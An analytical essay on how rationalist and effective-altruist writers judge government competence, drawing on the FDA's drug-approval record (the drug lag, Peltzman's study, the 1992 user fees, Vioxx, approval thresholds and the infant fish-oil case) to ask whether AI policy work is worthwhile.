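# Rationalist and effective-altruist judgments of government competence, from the FDA to COVID-19 and AI

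## The writers, their economics and the question about AI

Rationalists and effective altruists are two overlapping communities, and many of their best-known writers think governments handle danger badly. The rationalists are the writers and readers of the blog Overcoming Bias, the forum LessWrong and the blogs of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. They share an interest in reasoning better, and many came to believe early on that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to catastrophe. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members fund and work on global health, animal welfare and the risks of AI.

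Their opinion of government affects a practical choice for people worried about AI, who can do technical research to make the systems themselves safe or policy work to get governments to act. If governments will bungle AI whatever advice they get, policy work is mostly wasted, and research that a company can adopt on its own looks like a better use of a career. But if governments take good advice even some of the time, policy work may achieve more, since a law also binds companies that would ignore the research. The choice therefore depends on how one expects governments to behave, and both communities have based their expectations heavily on medicine, first on drug regulation and then on the COVID-19 pandemic.

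These writers often discuss two American agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug or vaccine may go on sale, after the maker submits evidence that it is safe and effective. During a declared emergency, the FDA can also grant an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use a test, drug or vaccine that has not gone through full approval. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks outbreaks, runs laboratories and issues health advice, but does not license medicines.

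### Public choice

The more careful critics of the FDA blame bad incentives rather than stupid staff. The economist Cochrane (2021), commenting on an essay in which Alexander attacked the agency, argued that anything that stays broken for long is the result of bad incentives. This view comes from public choice, the branch of economics that explains government decisions by the incentives of voters, politicians and officials. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) is its founding text, and later economists added mechanisms that rationalist writers use constantly, often without naming them.

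Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups often beat large ones. If a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar a year and passes the money to ten firms, each firm gains $30 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule. No person will give up an afternoon to save a dollar, and each can hope that somebody else will. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and dispersed costs, and it means the rule can survive for decades even if it does more harm than good.

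George Stigler applied a similar logic to regulators in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). An industry is small, organized and strongly interested in the rules that govern it, so over time it tends to gain control of those rules and use them for its own profit. This is usually called regulatory capture. Capture could make drug regulation looser or stricter, because an established company may want easy approval for its own products or may welcome expensive trials that smaller rivals cannot afford.

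William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) is about officials' incentives. The head of a bureau gains pay, staff and standing as the budget grows. The legislature that funds the bureau cannot easily find out what the work should cost, because the bureau is often the only supplier. Niskanen concluded that bureaus grow larger than the public would want if it knew the price.

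Voters could in principle punish all of this. Anthony Downs pointed out in 1957 that a single vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen gains nothing by spending a week studying drug regulation. Bryan Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) argues that voters also err in the same direction, for instance by underrating markets and foreign trade. Random errors from ignorance would roughly cancel over millions of votes, but shared errors do not. Caplan's explanation is that an individual voter can hold a comfortable false belief without suffering for it.

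### Blame asymmetry

Critics of the FDA argue mostly from blame asymmetry, meaning that officials suffer for harm from what they approved but seldom for harm from what they delayed or refused. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, a page by the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, explains the reasoning. If the agency allows a harmful drug, reporters can film the victims and interview their parents, but if it holds back a good drug, the people who die for lack of it usually never learn that it existed. Tabarrok calls these people the invisible graveyard. Complaints, lawsuits and medical review also lead someone to correct the mistake of allowing a harmful drug, while nothing comparable pushes an agency to correct a delay.

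Their best anecdote comes from Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994. In the early 1980s, his team was ready to recommend genetically engineered human insulin only four months after receiving the application, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because of how such a fast approval would look if anything went wrong. Miller attributed this attitude to episodes like the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the FDA approved and which left a small number of people temporarily paralyzed. Congressional hearings and angry editorials followed. The insulin story is one critic's recollection, and the agency did approve the drug in 1982, within about half a year of the application. But it still shows an official refusing to approve a drug he had no doubts about because he feared blame.

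An invented example shows how much that fear can sway a well-meaning official. A reviewer must either approve a new drug now or ask for another trial, which will take a year and show whether the drug works or is harmful. If the drug works, approving it now saves 1,000 people over that year. If it is harmful, it kills 200 before the agency withdraws it. The reviewer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it works. On average, then, approval now saves 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 people and kills 0.1 × 200 = 20, for a net gain of 880 lives.

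Suppose that people trace every death from the drug back to her, but only 2 percent of the deaths from delay. She can then expect blame for 20 deaths if she approves the drug and 18 (0.9 × 1,000 × 0.02) if she delays it. If avoiding blame matters much to her, she will wait. She can do so without being callous, because she will never hear about the other 882 people.

This changes how sure she has to be that the drug works before she approves it. Let *p* be the chance that it works, *B* the lives that early approval would save and *H* the deaths a bad drug would cause. Let *v* be the share of deaths from delay that people trace to her, and *h* the share of deaths from the drug. She approves when *p* × *v* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *h* × *H*, or when *p* is above *hH* / (*hH* + *vB*). If she counts every life equally, the threshold is 200 / 1,200, or 17 percent. If she counts only the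 deaths that people trace to her, it is 200 / 220, or 91 percent, so she would not approve a drug with a 90 percent chance of working.

The remedies that follow from this change the agency's incentives, not its staff. Cochrane endorsed several of Alexander's proposals: stop FDA approval from obliging insurers and the government to pay for a drug, limit the agency to publishing what is known about each drug, and increase its budget when it approves more drugs. The last proposal would bias the agency toward approval instead of caution.

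### From George Mason University to LessWrong

Buchanan moved to George Mason University in Virginia in 1983, and a generation later several economists there were writing blogs that the first rationalists read. Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote much of it before founding LessWrong in 2009. Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen wrote Marginal Revolution. Caplan blogged at Econlib, a strongly free-market economics site.

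The citations soon went both ways. Yudkowsky cited Tabarrok's work on the FDA, and when Alexander published his attack on the agency in 2021, Tabarrok shared it with his own readers. One of them, the blogger Kevin Drum, criticized it in detail in *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*. Econlib's *Scott Alexander on the FDA* (2021) relayed the same essay, including Alexander's remark that he was not sure he could do any better as a politician under the same constraints.

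The fullest rationalist version of the theory is Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), which is about when an individual can reasonably expect to know better than an institution. Its running example is a fish-oil infusion for infants that American hospitals could not easily get. Yudkowsky sorts institutional failure under three causes. One is that the decision-maker would gain little, or would lose, by doing what helps others, as with the FDA reviewer. Another is that the decision-maker cannot tell someone who has the necessary information from people making false claims. A used-car buyer has this problem, since honest and dishonest sellers both say that the engine is sound.

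The remaining cause is a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by changing course alone. It is bad when a better arrangement would be just as stable but people have no way of moving to it together. In the dialogue *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a cynical economist named Cecie applies the idea to elections. Dennis likes Carol best, then Bob, then Alice. Carol is running third, so Dennis votes for Bob to avoid wasting his vote. Everyone else who likes Carol does the same, and the results never show how much support she has. Similarly, if journalists treat a politician's unusual proposal as a blunder, it becomes one, and other politicians keep quiet. Yudkowsky thought that human-level AI had been surrounded by such a silence until 2014, when an offhand remark by Elon Musk about "summoning the demon" broke it after a sober essay by Stephen Hawking had failed to.

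Politics surely explains some of the readiness to accept all this. *Survey Results*, Alexander's report on the first LessWrong survey in 2009, counted 62 libertarians (45 percent) among the 138 people who gave a usable answer on politics, along with 53 liberals, 17 socialists and 6 conservatives. The average respondent had read about half of Overcoming Bias. As the site grew, the libertarian share fell to 32 percent in 2011, when more than a thousand people replied. *2022 Survey Results* reports 34 percent, but only 186 people took part that year. By 2024 self-described liberals outnumbered libertarians 94 to 71.

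Effective altruists are a different group politically. In one of the movement's own surveys, about 7 percent of respondents called themselves libertarian and 70 percent placed themselves on the left.

A commenter on *Where does this community lean politically* notes that the answer may depend on whether "the community" means everyone who reads LessWrong or the much smaller group who write well-received posts. The surveys also asked respondents for a political label, not their view of the FDA. Still, libertarians were the largest group in 2009, though not a majority, and they were a small minority among effective altruists. Libertarian politics may explain why the economics found an audience so quickly on LessWrong, but not why left-leaning effective altruists would take the argument seriously, so the argument has to be judged on its merits.

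### Whether the theory explains too much

The main substantive objection to public choice theory is that it can explain anything. It can attribute a slow FDA to officials' fear of blame and a lax FDA to capture by industry. Because it can explain either outcome after the fact, neither is evidence for it.

The FDA has drawn both complaints. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024), in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA*, discuss several disputed drug approvals that the agency defended partly by arguing that they would support innovation in the drugs' fields. Some observers were surprised that this entered a judgment about safety and effectiveness. *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom health-law center, describes a patchwork in which the agency has significantly lowered its standards in some areas, and many companies have moved into those areas. The direction of the error matters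 for anyone reasoning from drugs to AI, because a regulator that leans toward delay would at least hold back a dangerous AI system, while a captured one would let it through.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, where a skeptic asks Cecie what her theory could predict, given that she thinks American and European politics are both badly designed. She answers that the two fail differently, and that unusual ideas, good and bad, get a hearing in parliament sooner where parties win seats in proportion to their votes. This is the right kind of answer, but her illustrations are mostly changes that had already happened, such as the sudden acceptance of gay marriage in the United States.

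A stronger reply starts from AIDS. Klein and Tabarrok concede that FDA officials were criticized for withholding AIDS drugs, because the patients were organized and vocal. In the invented example, suppose such patients raise the share of delay deaths that people trace to the reviewer from 2 percent to 20 percent. The confidence she needs to approve the drug then drops from 91 percent to 50 percent. Suppose also that the drug's own victims are hard to identify, because it causes a few extra heart attacks among people who were already ill. If people trace only 2 percent of those deaths to her, the threshold falls to 2 percent, far below the 17 percent that would save the most lives, and the blame-averse official is now too lax. The theory therefore allows for both errors, but which one it predicts depends on who can see which victims. A critic can establish that before looking at what the agency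 did, so the prediction can turn out to be wrong.

Few popular stories about the FDA come with that groundwork. The LessWrong post *A deeper look at doxepin and the FDA* re-examined one, about a company that had to pay for trials of an old drug already known to work, and found the outcome fairly good. Its author warned that activists who base their judgment mostly on such stories run a huge risk of bias, and suggested proposing specific changes and predicting their effects.

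Yudkowsky's book contains an example of the danger. Cecie says that hospitals, with few exceptions, publish no figures on how their patients fare, because no hospital would gain by going first. Yet the American government had been publishing such figures for several years on its Hospital Compare website. The coordination problem was real, but a government had partly solved it. Yudkowsky warned that people who look for institutional failure carelessly will always find it, whether or not it is there, though he thought careful checking could tell the difference.

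The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers a rival account in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA's control over drugs. He argues that FDA officials guard the agency's reputation, which gives it its power, among audiences that include Congress, the courts, drug companies, scientists, doctors and patients. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. Companies then had strong reason to defer to an agency that judges and doctors trusted.

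This account often leads to the same prediction as blame asymmetry. An agency cannot easily take back an approval without admitting a mistake, so its officials are slow to grant approval. But delay can also damage an agency's reputation for scientific skill or for compassion toward the sick. The blame argument also leaves out a benefit of caution, which is that doctors prescribe new drugs with some confidence because the FDA has examined them.

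Carpenter's theory can be abused in the same way as its rival, because an agency has so many audiences that a writer can always find one that a given decision pleased. But if the theory is right that the FDA's habits grew out of decades of protecting its reputation, those habits are weak evidence about how a new AI agency with no established reputation would behave.

### Four questions about competence

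Broad verdicts on government tend to combine several kinds of failure. In March 2020 the economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib that the US government was woefully unprepared for COVID-19, as well as for accidental nuclear war, asteroid strikes and "AI run amok." He did not blame the officials, who he thought were often quite talented. He noted that experts had predicted a pandemic many times, and that programs set up after the SARS outbreak had lapsed within a few years as people lost interest. He also cited stocks of surgical masks that were barely a tenth of what the country needed, and testing that was spreading far more slowly than in South Korea. A reader replied the same day that South Korea's government was evidently coping.

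Sumner's post combines several separate questions. The first is whether a government notices a danger. His evidence shows that experts gave warnings, but a warning doesn't prove that anyone in power took it in. The second is whether the government decides well, given what it knows. Letting the SARS programs lapse was a decision, and someone could have decided differently. The third is whether the government can carry out its decisions, an ability political scientists call state capacity. Slow testing may be a failure of capacity even where everyone agrees on the goal.

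The last question is whether a government responds to outside advice. Sumner's example came from the 2008 financial crisis. As an academic, Ben Bernanke had proposed ways for a central bank to fight a slump once interest rates reach zero, but as head of the Federal Reserve he could not convince his colleagues to adopt them. For someone choosing between technical research and policy work, this is probably the most important question, because policy work from outside depends on somebody in government listening. A government that is slow to notice problems and clumsy in execution can still be worth advising if it listens.

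## The claim that slow drug approval costs lives

The modern argument over the FDA goes back to thalidomide. Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative, which kept it out of American pharmacies, but many Americans took it anyway because the law then put almost no limits on experimental use. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave the drug to about 20,000 patients. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients it was experimental. Ten American women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

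Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Under the 1938 law they amended, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed time. The amendments required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a new drug worked. They also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over experiments on people.

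The requirement to prove efficacy had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well enough as a sedative and which the FDA had stopped under the old safety rule. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) traces the idea to Senate hearings that Estes Kefauver opened in 1959. Witnesses there accused companies of selling dubious new drugs at high prices, and alarm over thalidomide later got a law passed. A critic can therefore oppose the efficacy requirement without wishing that the FDA had approved thalidomide. The burden on companies did grow. Seidman notes that Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it marketed in 1958 and more than 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968.

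### Late drugs and missing drugs

Tabarrok's "invisible graveyard" includes people who died because an existing drug reached them late, and people who died because nobody developed a drug for them, perhaps because the trials would have cost more than the drug could earn. He emphasizes the drugs that were never developed in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organization. He argues that a cautious FDA requires larger trials, which cost more, so companies bring it fewer drugs in later years.

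Alexander draws the same distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, his 2021 attack on the FDA. The agency had just approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears plaques from the brain but had not clearly helped patients, and critics took this as a sign that its standards had slipped. Alexander agreed that the drug was probably bad. But he replied that the same kind of fast approval had brought in the AIDS drugs, and that if it moved them forward by even a few years, it probably prevented 100,000 deaths. A few successes on that scale, he argued, would make up for many failures. He thought the greatest harm, though, came from the billion-dollar cost of getting a drug approved, which keeps thousands of life-saving drugs from being developed.

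Researchers can study delayed drugs by comparing approval dates, but this method doesn't work for drugs that never reached the market. The remedies also differ, because hiring more reviewers shortens the wait for a finished drug but does little for one that a company abandoned over the cost of trials.

### The lag behind Britain

The best early evidence on drug delays came from the pharmacologist William Wardell. His 1973 paper, *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, listed the new drugs introduced in each country from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Among drugs that reached the two countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The gap was widest for diuretics and for heart, lung, stomach and antibacterial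 drugs.

A comparison that starts in 1962 cannot by itself show that the 1962 law caused the gap. Wardell assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs more similarly before 1962. Peltzman used Wardell's data to provide some of the missing pre-1962 comparison. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only 0.52 times as many. The United States fell behind at about the time one would expect if the law were responsible.

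*The drug lag*, a study of the years 1977 to 1987, found that 114 drugs reached Britain first and 41 reached the United States first. The average delay stayed at 1.9 years in both halves of the period. For respiratory drugs it was 5.1 years. Econlib cites a longer delay from Tufts University, where researchers found that 72 percent of the drugs approved in America in 1985 and 1986 had been on sale abroad for an average of 5.5 years. That average is higher because it leaves out the drugs that America got first and counts any foreign market, not just Britain.

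None of these figures is a count of deaths. To estimate deaths from years of delay, one has to know how well each drug worked, how many people needed it and what they took instead. The strongest case is heart disease, the leading cause of death. Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* points out that the FDA approved no new blood-pressure drug between 1963 and 1973, while Britain kept getting new ones. It is hard to believe that nobody died as a result. But Britain also had more toxic effects from new drugs, as one would expect since it had more of them. One of its extra heart drugs, practolol, seriously damaged some patients' eyes, and the maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

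### Before and after 1962

The economist Peltzman tried to measure the missing drugs as well as the late ones. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A new chemical entity is a drug with a formula that nobody has marketed before, rather than a new combination or brand of an old one.

A fall after a law is not necessarily a fall because of it, so Peltzman built a model of what would have happened otherwise. He assumed that companies want more drugs on the market when they expect the market to grow, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. This gives the equation

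*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

where *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* and *P* are recent prescriptions and spending on doctors (in logarithms), and *N* is the number of drugs that companies have already introduced. He estimated the four constants from the years 1948 to 1962 and then ran the equation forward. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, which was 25 more than companies actually introduced, and he blamed the law for the whole difference.

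The obvious weakness is that Peltzman estimated four constants from only 15 yearly observations. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a repost of material from Klein and Tabarrok's website, defends the forecast because the model closely tracked the market before 1962. It adds the condition that all else had remained equal, which a skeptic would dispute. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries of the postwar years, and thalidomide may have made companies and doctors more careful whatever Congress did. The equation has no term that could capture either change. The number of new drugs had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model treats that drop as part of an ordinary market cycle and predicts a recovery, so his result depends on whether the recovery would have come without the law.

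The British figures are a useful check, because a worldwide shortage of discoveries would have reduced the number of new drugs in Britain too. If America had kept its 1960–61 position relative to Britain, it would have introduced a little over twice as many drugs as it did in the late 1960s. Peltzman's model implies about three times as many. He argued that the British comparison understates the damage, since British companies also sold in America and dropped some drugs because of the American law. Even on the lower figure, the law probably prevented a large share of the new drugs America would otherwise have had.

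Whether patients were worse off depends on what the lost drugs were worth. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had believed false claims before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as they learned the truth. He compared demand for drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that little money had been wasted on useless drugs. In Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

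This reasoning only works if doctors can tell within four years that a drug is useless. Seidman thought that they generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. A doctor whose patients get better anyway has no reason to stop prescribing a useless drug, so demand for it would stay as strong as demand for a good one. Peltzman checked his result against expert ratings of the drugs and reached the same conclusion, which answers part of the objection. But his article left safety aside and measured losses in dollars. It is evidence that the law slowed innovation at a high economic cost, but it does little to show how many people died.

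### Faster reviews after 1992

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In exchange, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, which later became ten months for ordinary drugs. The law did not change the standard of proof, so researchers could isolate the effect of faster review fairly well.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the faster system and later withdrew for safety reasons was about 56,000 life-years. They calculated the gain by converting estimated economic benefits of $14–31 billion into life-years at $100,000 each, not by counting patients who lived longer. Between $7 billion and $11 billion of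 those benefits was profit for drug companies.

A bigger problem is that the figure for harm relied on voluntary reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies, and most side effects never get reported. By that count, the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004, killed 1,349 people. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared heart attacks among patients in a large California health plan. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. Their figures imply that 44 percent of the victims died, which would mean about 38,700 deaths at the lower estimate. If each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assumed, this one drug caused the loss of about 627,000 life-years, twice the highest estimate of what the whole law had gained.

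An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a model built on assumptions. A slower FDA might also have approved Vioxx, in which case the 1992 law did not cause the deaths. So the Vioxx estimate does not prove that faster review was a mistake, but it means that 56,000 life-years was never an upper limit. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. That corresponds to about the same number of life-years, so it is not an upper limit either.

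Critics of the FDA like the 1992 law. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, Klein and Tabarrok say it cut delay without letting through more bad drugs, since the share of drugs the FDA later withdrew did not rise. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, and his co-authors suspected that reviewers facing a deadline would approve drugs they had not finished examining. In March 2008 they reported that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. A serious problem meant withdrawal or a "black box," the FDA's strongest warning label.

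According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA objected that its records showed different approval dates, and Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, said the agency does not approve drugs before it is ready. Carpenter rechecked the data and published them. He admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

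Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of corrections changed the comparison considerably, though a threefold difference remained. The deadline might not have caused that difference, because reviewers may decide easy applications early and need all the available time for drugs with worrying side effects. But the finding is a reason to doubt that faster review was harmless, and the overall withdrawal rate could easily obscure any harm.

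### How much proof to ask for

FDA review is only part of the wait for a new drug. The trials take years, and their size depends partly on how sure the agency wants to be that a drug works. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how sure it should be for each disease. They concluded that for pancreatic cancer, the FDA should approve roughly ten times as many ineffective drugs as it does.

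A useless drug may do well in a trial by luck, leading to a false approval, or a good drug may do badly by luck, leading to a false rejection. The usual standard is a cutoff that a useless drug would pass 2.5 percent of the time. Loosening this standard means more false approvals and fewer false rejections. A bigger trial can reduce both, but it takes longer and puts more people on the worse treatment.

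Montazerhodjat and Lo, in a 2015 working paper of the same title, set out the method. They gave each disease a severity score between 0 and 1, based on how many patients die of it and how badly it disables the rest. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The severity score is the cost per patient of a false rejection. For false approvals they used the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07, for every drug. They assumed that a drug entering a trial has a 50 percent chance of working. Leaving out the costs of the trial itself, the expected cost per patient is then

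½ × 0.07 × (rate of false approval) + ½ × severity × (rate of false rejection)

Let *d* be the average score that a working drug would get in the trial, measured in standard errors, when a useless drug would average zero. Larger trials have a larger *d*. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

*d*/2 − ln(severity/0.07)/*d*

For pancreatic cancer, a false rejection does about ten times as much harm as a false approval. Patients who will soon die without a new treatment lose much more when the FDA rejects a drug that works than when it approves one that does nothing. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes *d* about 2.8. The cutoff is therefore about 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96, and about 28 percent of useless drugs would pass.

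For prostate cancer, the two errors do about the same harm, so the logarithm is close to zero. The best trial is much larger, with 2,414 patients in each group and a *d* of about 4.3. The cutoff is about 2.25, which only 1.2 percent of useless drugs would pass. It is stricter mostly because the trial is larger, and with so many patients a strict test can still pass nearly every effective drug.

| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best false-approval rate |
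|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.86% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.64% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.05% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.25% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.32% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.22% |

Alexander called this paper roughly the state of the art and summarized it in Astral Codex Ten as finding "a tiny few disease categories where the FDA might be slightly too aggressive," while the agency was much too conservative overall. That is defensible as a count of diseases, since the best rate in the 2015 version is above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for five. But those five (diabetes, chronic lung disease, kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer) make up about three quarters of the cases in the table, and for them the usual standard lets through about twice as many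 useless drugs as it should. The table also covers only leading causes of death, so it leaves out most of the milder conditions for which the model would recommend more caution.

He also introduced the paper as an example of research on the last few decades of approved drugs, comparing lives lost to delay with lives lost to side effects, but it did not examine any real drug or measure any delay at the FDA. The paper does say that current standards lean toward avoiding false approvals, which supports Alexander, but it also calls criticism of regulators that ignores the burden of each disease "uninformed and vacuous." Tabarrok's account in FEE was more careful, since he mentioned prostate cancer and gave the numbers.

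The paper supports looser cutoffs for deadly diseases, but not smaller trials in general. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial is larger than a conventional one with a 90 percent chance of detecting a working drug. The exact cutoffs also depend heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that if this chance is 60 percent instead of 50 for a pancreatic cancer drug, the best false-approval rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If it is 30 percent, their formula gives a rate just under 20 percent for a trial of the same size.

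The model leaves out the FDA's frequent request for two successful trials, a fact that supports the critics. A useless drug would pass both at the 2.5 percent level only about once in 1,600 attempts. When the agency insists on two trials, its standard is stricter than the model recommends for any disease on the list. Tabarrok also argues, as he often does, that mistaken approvals eventually get corrected, but correcting the approval of Vioxx took about five years.

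### Whether Americans still wait longer

The original drug lag has reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues compared the FDA with the European Medicines Agency in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. For drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's median review time was 322 days and the European agency's was 366. Of the drugs both approved, 64 percent reached the United States first. In a follow-up covering 2011 to 2015, the medians were 306 and 383 days.

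According to the FDA, no other country had yet approved about two thirds of the new drugs it approved in 2024. In 2025 the agency announced a voucher program that aims to cut some reviews to one or two months. Many Europeans also wait for a drug after its approval while their governments negotiate its price.

The lag of the 1970s is therefore badly out of date as a description of today's FDA. But companies have a reason to apply in America first, because they can charge more there, so the order of approvals exaggerates the FDA's lead. Approving drugs sooner than Europe also doesn't show that the FDA is fast enough, because both agencies require long trials before they will consider a drug. If those trials are too demanding, patients on both continents wait too long, even with no lag between them.

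### The drugs nobody tried to make

Alexander's case rests mostly on the missing drugs, but his claim that there are thousands of life-saving ones is much stronger than the evidence. Peltzman's study, which attributes the entire decline in new drugs to the 1962 law, estimates that America lost 25 new drugs a year. Even if that estimate is right and the loss continued at the same rate until Alexander wrote in 2021, the total would be about 1,500 drugs, many of which would have treated minor complaints or worked no better than existing ones.

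The FDA isn't responsible for the whole billion-dollar cost of developing a new drug either. Without the agency, companies would still run some trials to find out whether their drugs worked and to persuade doctors and insurers to pay for them, so the relevant figure is the extra cost of the FDA's requirements. That extra cost does the most damage when it is spread over few patients, as Seidman observed of rare diseases, for which a company may never earn back the money.

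Regulation can also encourage invention. Peltzman acknowledged that doctors might buy more new drugs if a trusted agency had checked them, but he did not find this in his data. A company that cannot sell a useless drug also has more reason to look for a useful one. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent reworking of his study, finds that easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 discouraged the development of new ones, though consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost.

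Counting the missing drugs would require knowing which projects companies would have started under looser rules and how many would have succeeded. Abandoned projects give only a rough idea, because most drugs that enter testing fail for scientific reasons. A single missing drug as good as the AIDS treatments would save more lives than hundreds of mediocre ones, so the estimate of lives lost depends mostly on how many such drugs one assumes.

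## The infant fish-oil drug and how its story was told

Yudkowsky and Alexander both used Omegaven, a fish-oil fluid that hospitals give to babies who cannot digest food, as a central example of what is wrong with the FDA. Yudkowsky built much of *Inadequate Equilibria* around it in 2017, and in 2021 Alexander cited it to show that the agency's mistakes over COVID-19 were typical. Both got important facts wrong, and so did Drum, the blogger who corrected Alexander.

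Some babies are born with a defective intestine, or lose most of it to surgery soon after birth. Doctors keep them alive with parenteral nutrition, pumping nutrients directly into a vein. The fluid has to contain fat, and until 2013 the only FDA-approved fat products were made from soybean oil. Many babies who need this feeding for weeks develop cholestasis, in which bile builds up in the liver. Severe cases end in liver failure, then a transplant or death. *Impact of Parenteral Lipid Emulsion Components on Cholestatic Liver Disease in Neonates* (Guthrie and Burrin, 2021) discusses three suspected causes: the mix of fatty acids in the oil, its plant sterols and its vitamin E content.

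### Gura's account

Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story* quotes at length from an award acceptance speech in which Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's Hospital, told the story. In 2002 a patient with a soy allergy needed intravenous feeding. A nutritionist who followed European medicine told Gura about Omegaven, and the FDA let her import it within 48 hours. The patient recovered. Gura gave the leftover fluid to Mark Puder, a researcher studying the liver disease in mice. The mice that received it stayed healthy.

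Few people believed the result. The team wrote almost 20 grant proposals, and funders kept replying that everyone knew the fat was not to blame. Fresenius Kabi, the drug's maker, did not want to sponsor the research either. In 2004 a newborn named Charlie was dying of liver disease, and his surgeon asked to try the fish oil. Charlie received it and also recovered. According to Gura, he was the first baby, and the first patient with liver disease, to be given Omegaven.

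The hospital then asked the FDA for permission for each similar baby, and the FDA kept agreeing. In 2005 the agency suggested that Gura apply for a regular investigational permit, which covers a whole study, and in 2006 it funded a small trial. Her first paper appeared that year after about a dozen rejections. In 2007 she began a press campaign to persuade Fresenius to seek American approval. The company applied in 2012, and the FDA approved the drug in July 2018.

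Gura's curriculum vitae, which the FDA has posted, lists her and Puder as inventors on patents for this treatment owned by the hospital's parent corporation. She also served on an FDA advisory committee from 2021 to 2024. These ties could bias her toward the drug and the agency, but other hospitals also describe getting the drug with the FDA's permission.

### Three versions

Yudkowsky took his facts largely from a popular diet book. He wrote that in 2012 only Boston Children's could provide the right formula, and that selling it across state lines was illegal. But UNMC's *Clinical trial holds hope for pediatric organ transplant patients* (2009) describes a Nebraska hospital about to start its own Omegaven trial. Texas Children's (2018) reports that the hospital had been giving the drug to newborns for more than a decade by the time the drug was approved.

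Yudkowsky's explanation for the lack of a large study was more accurate than his facts about the drug. His character Cecie blames academic incentives, because a scientist wins little fame by confirming someone else's discovery. This explanation fits Gura's trouble with funders and journals fairly well, and it doesn't blame the FDA.

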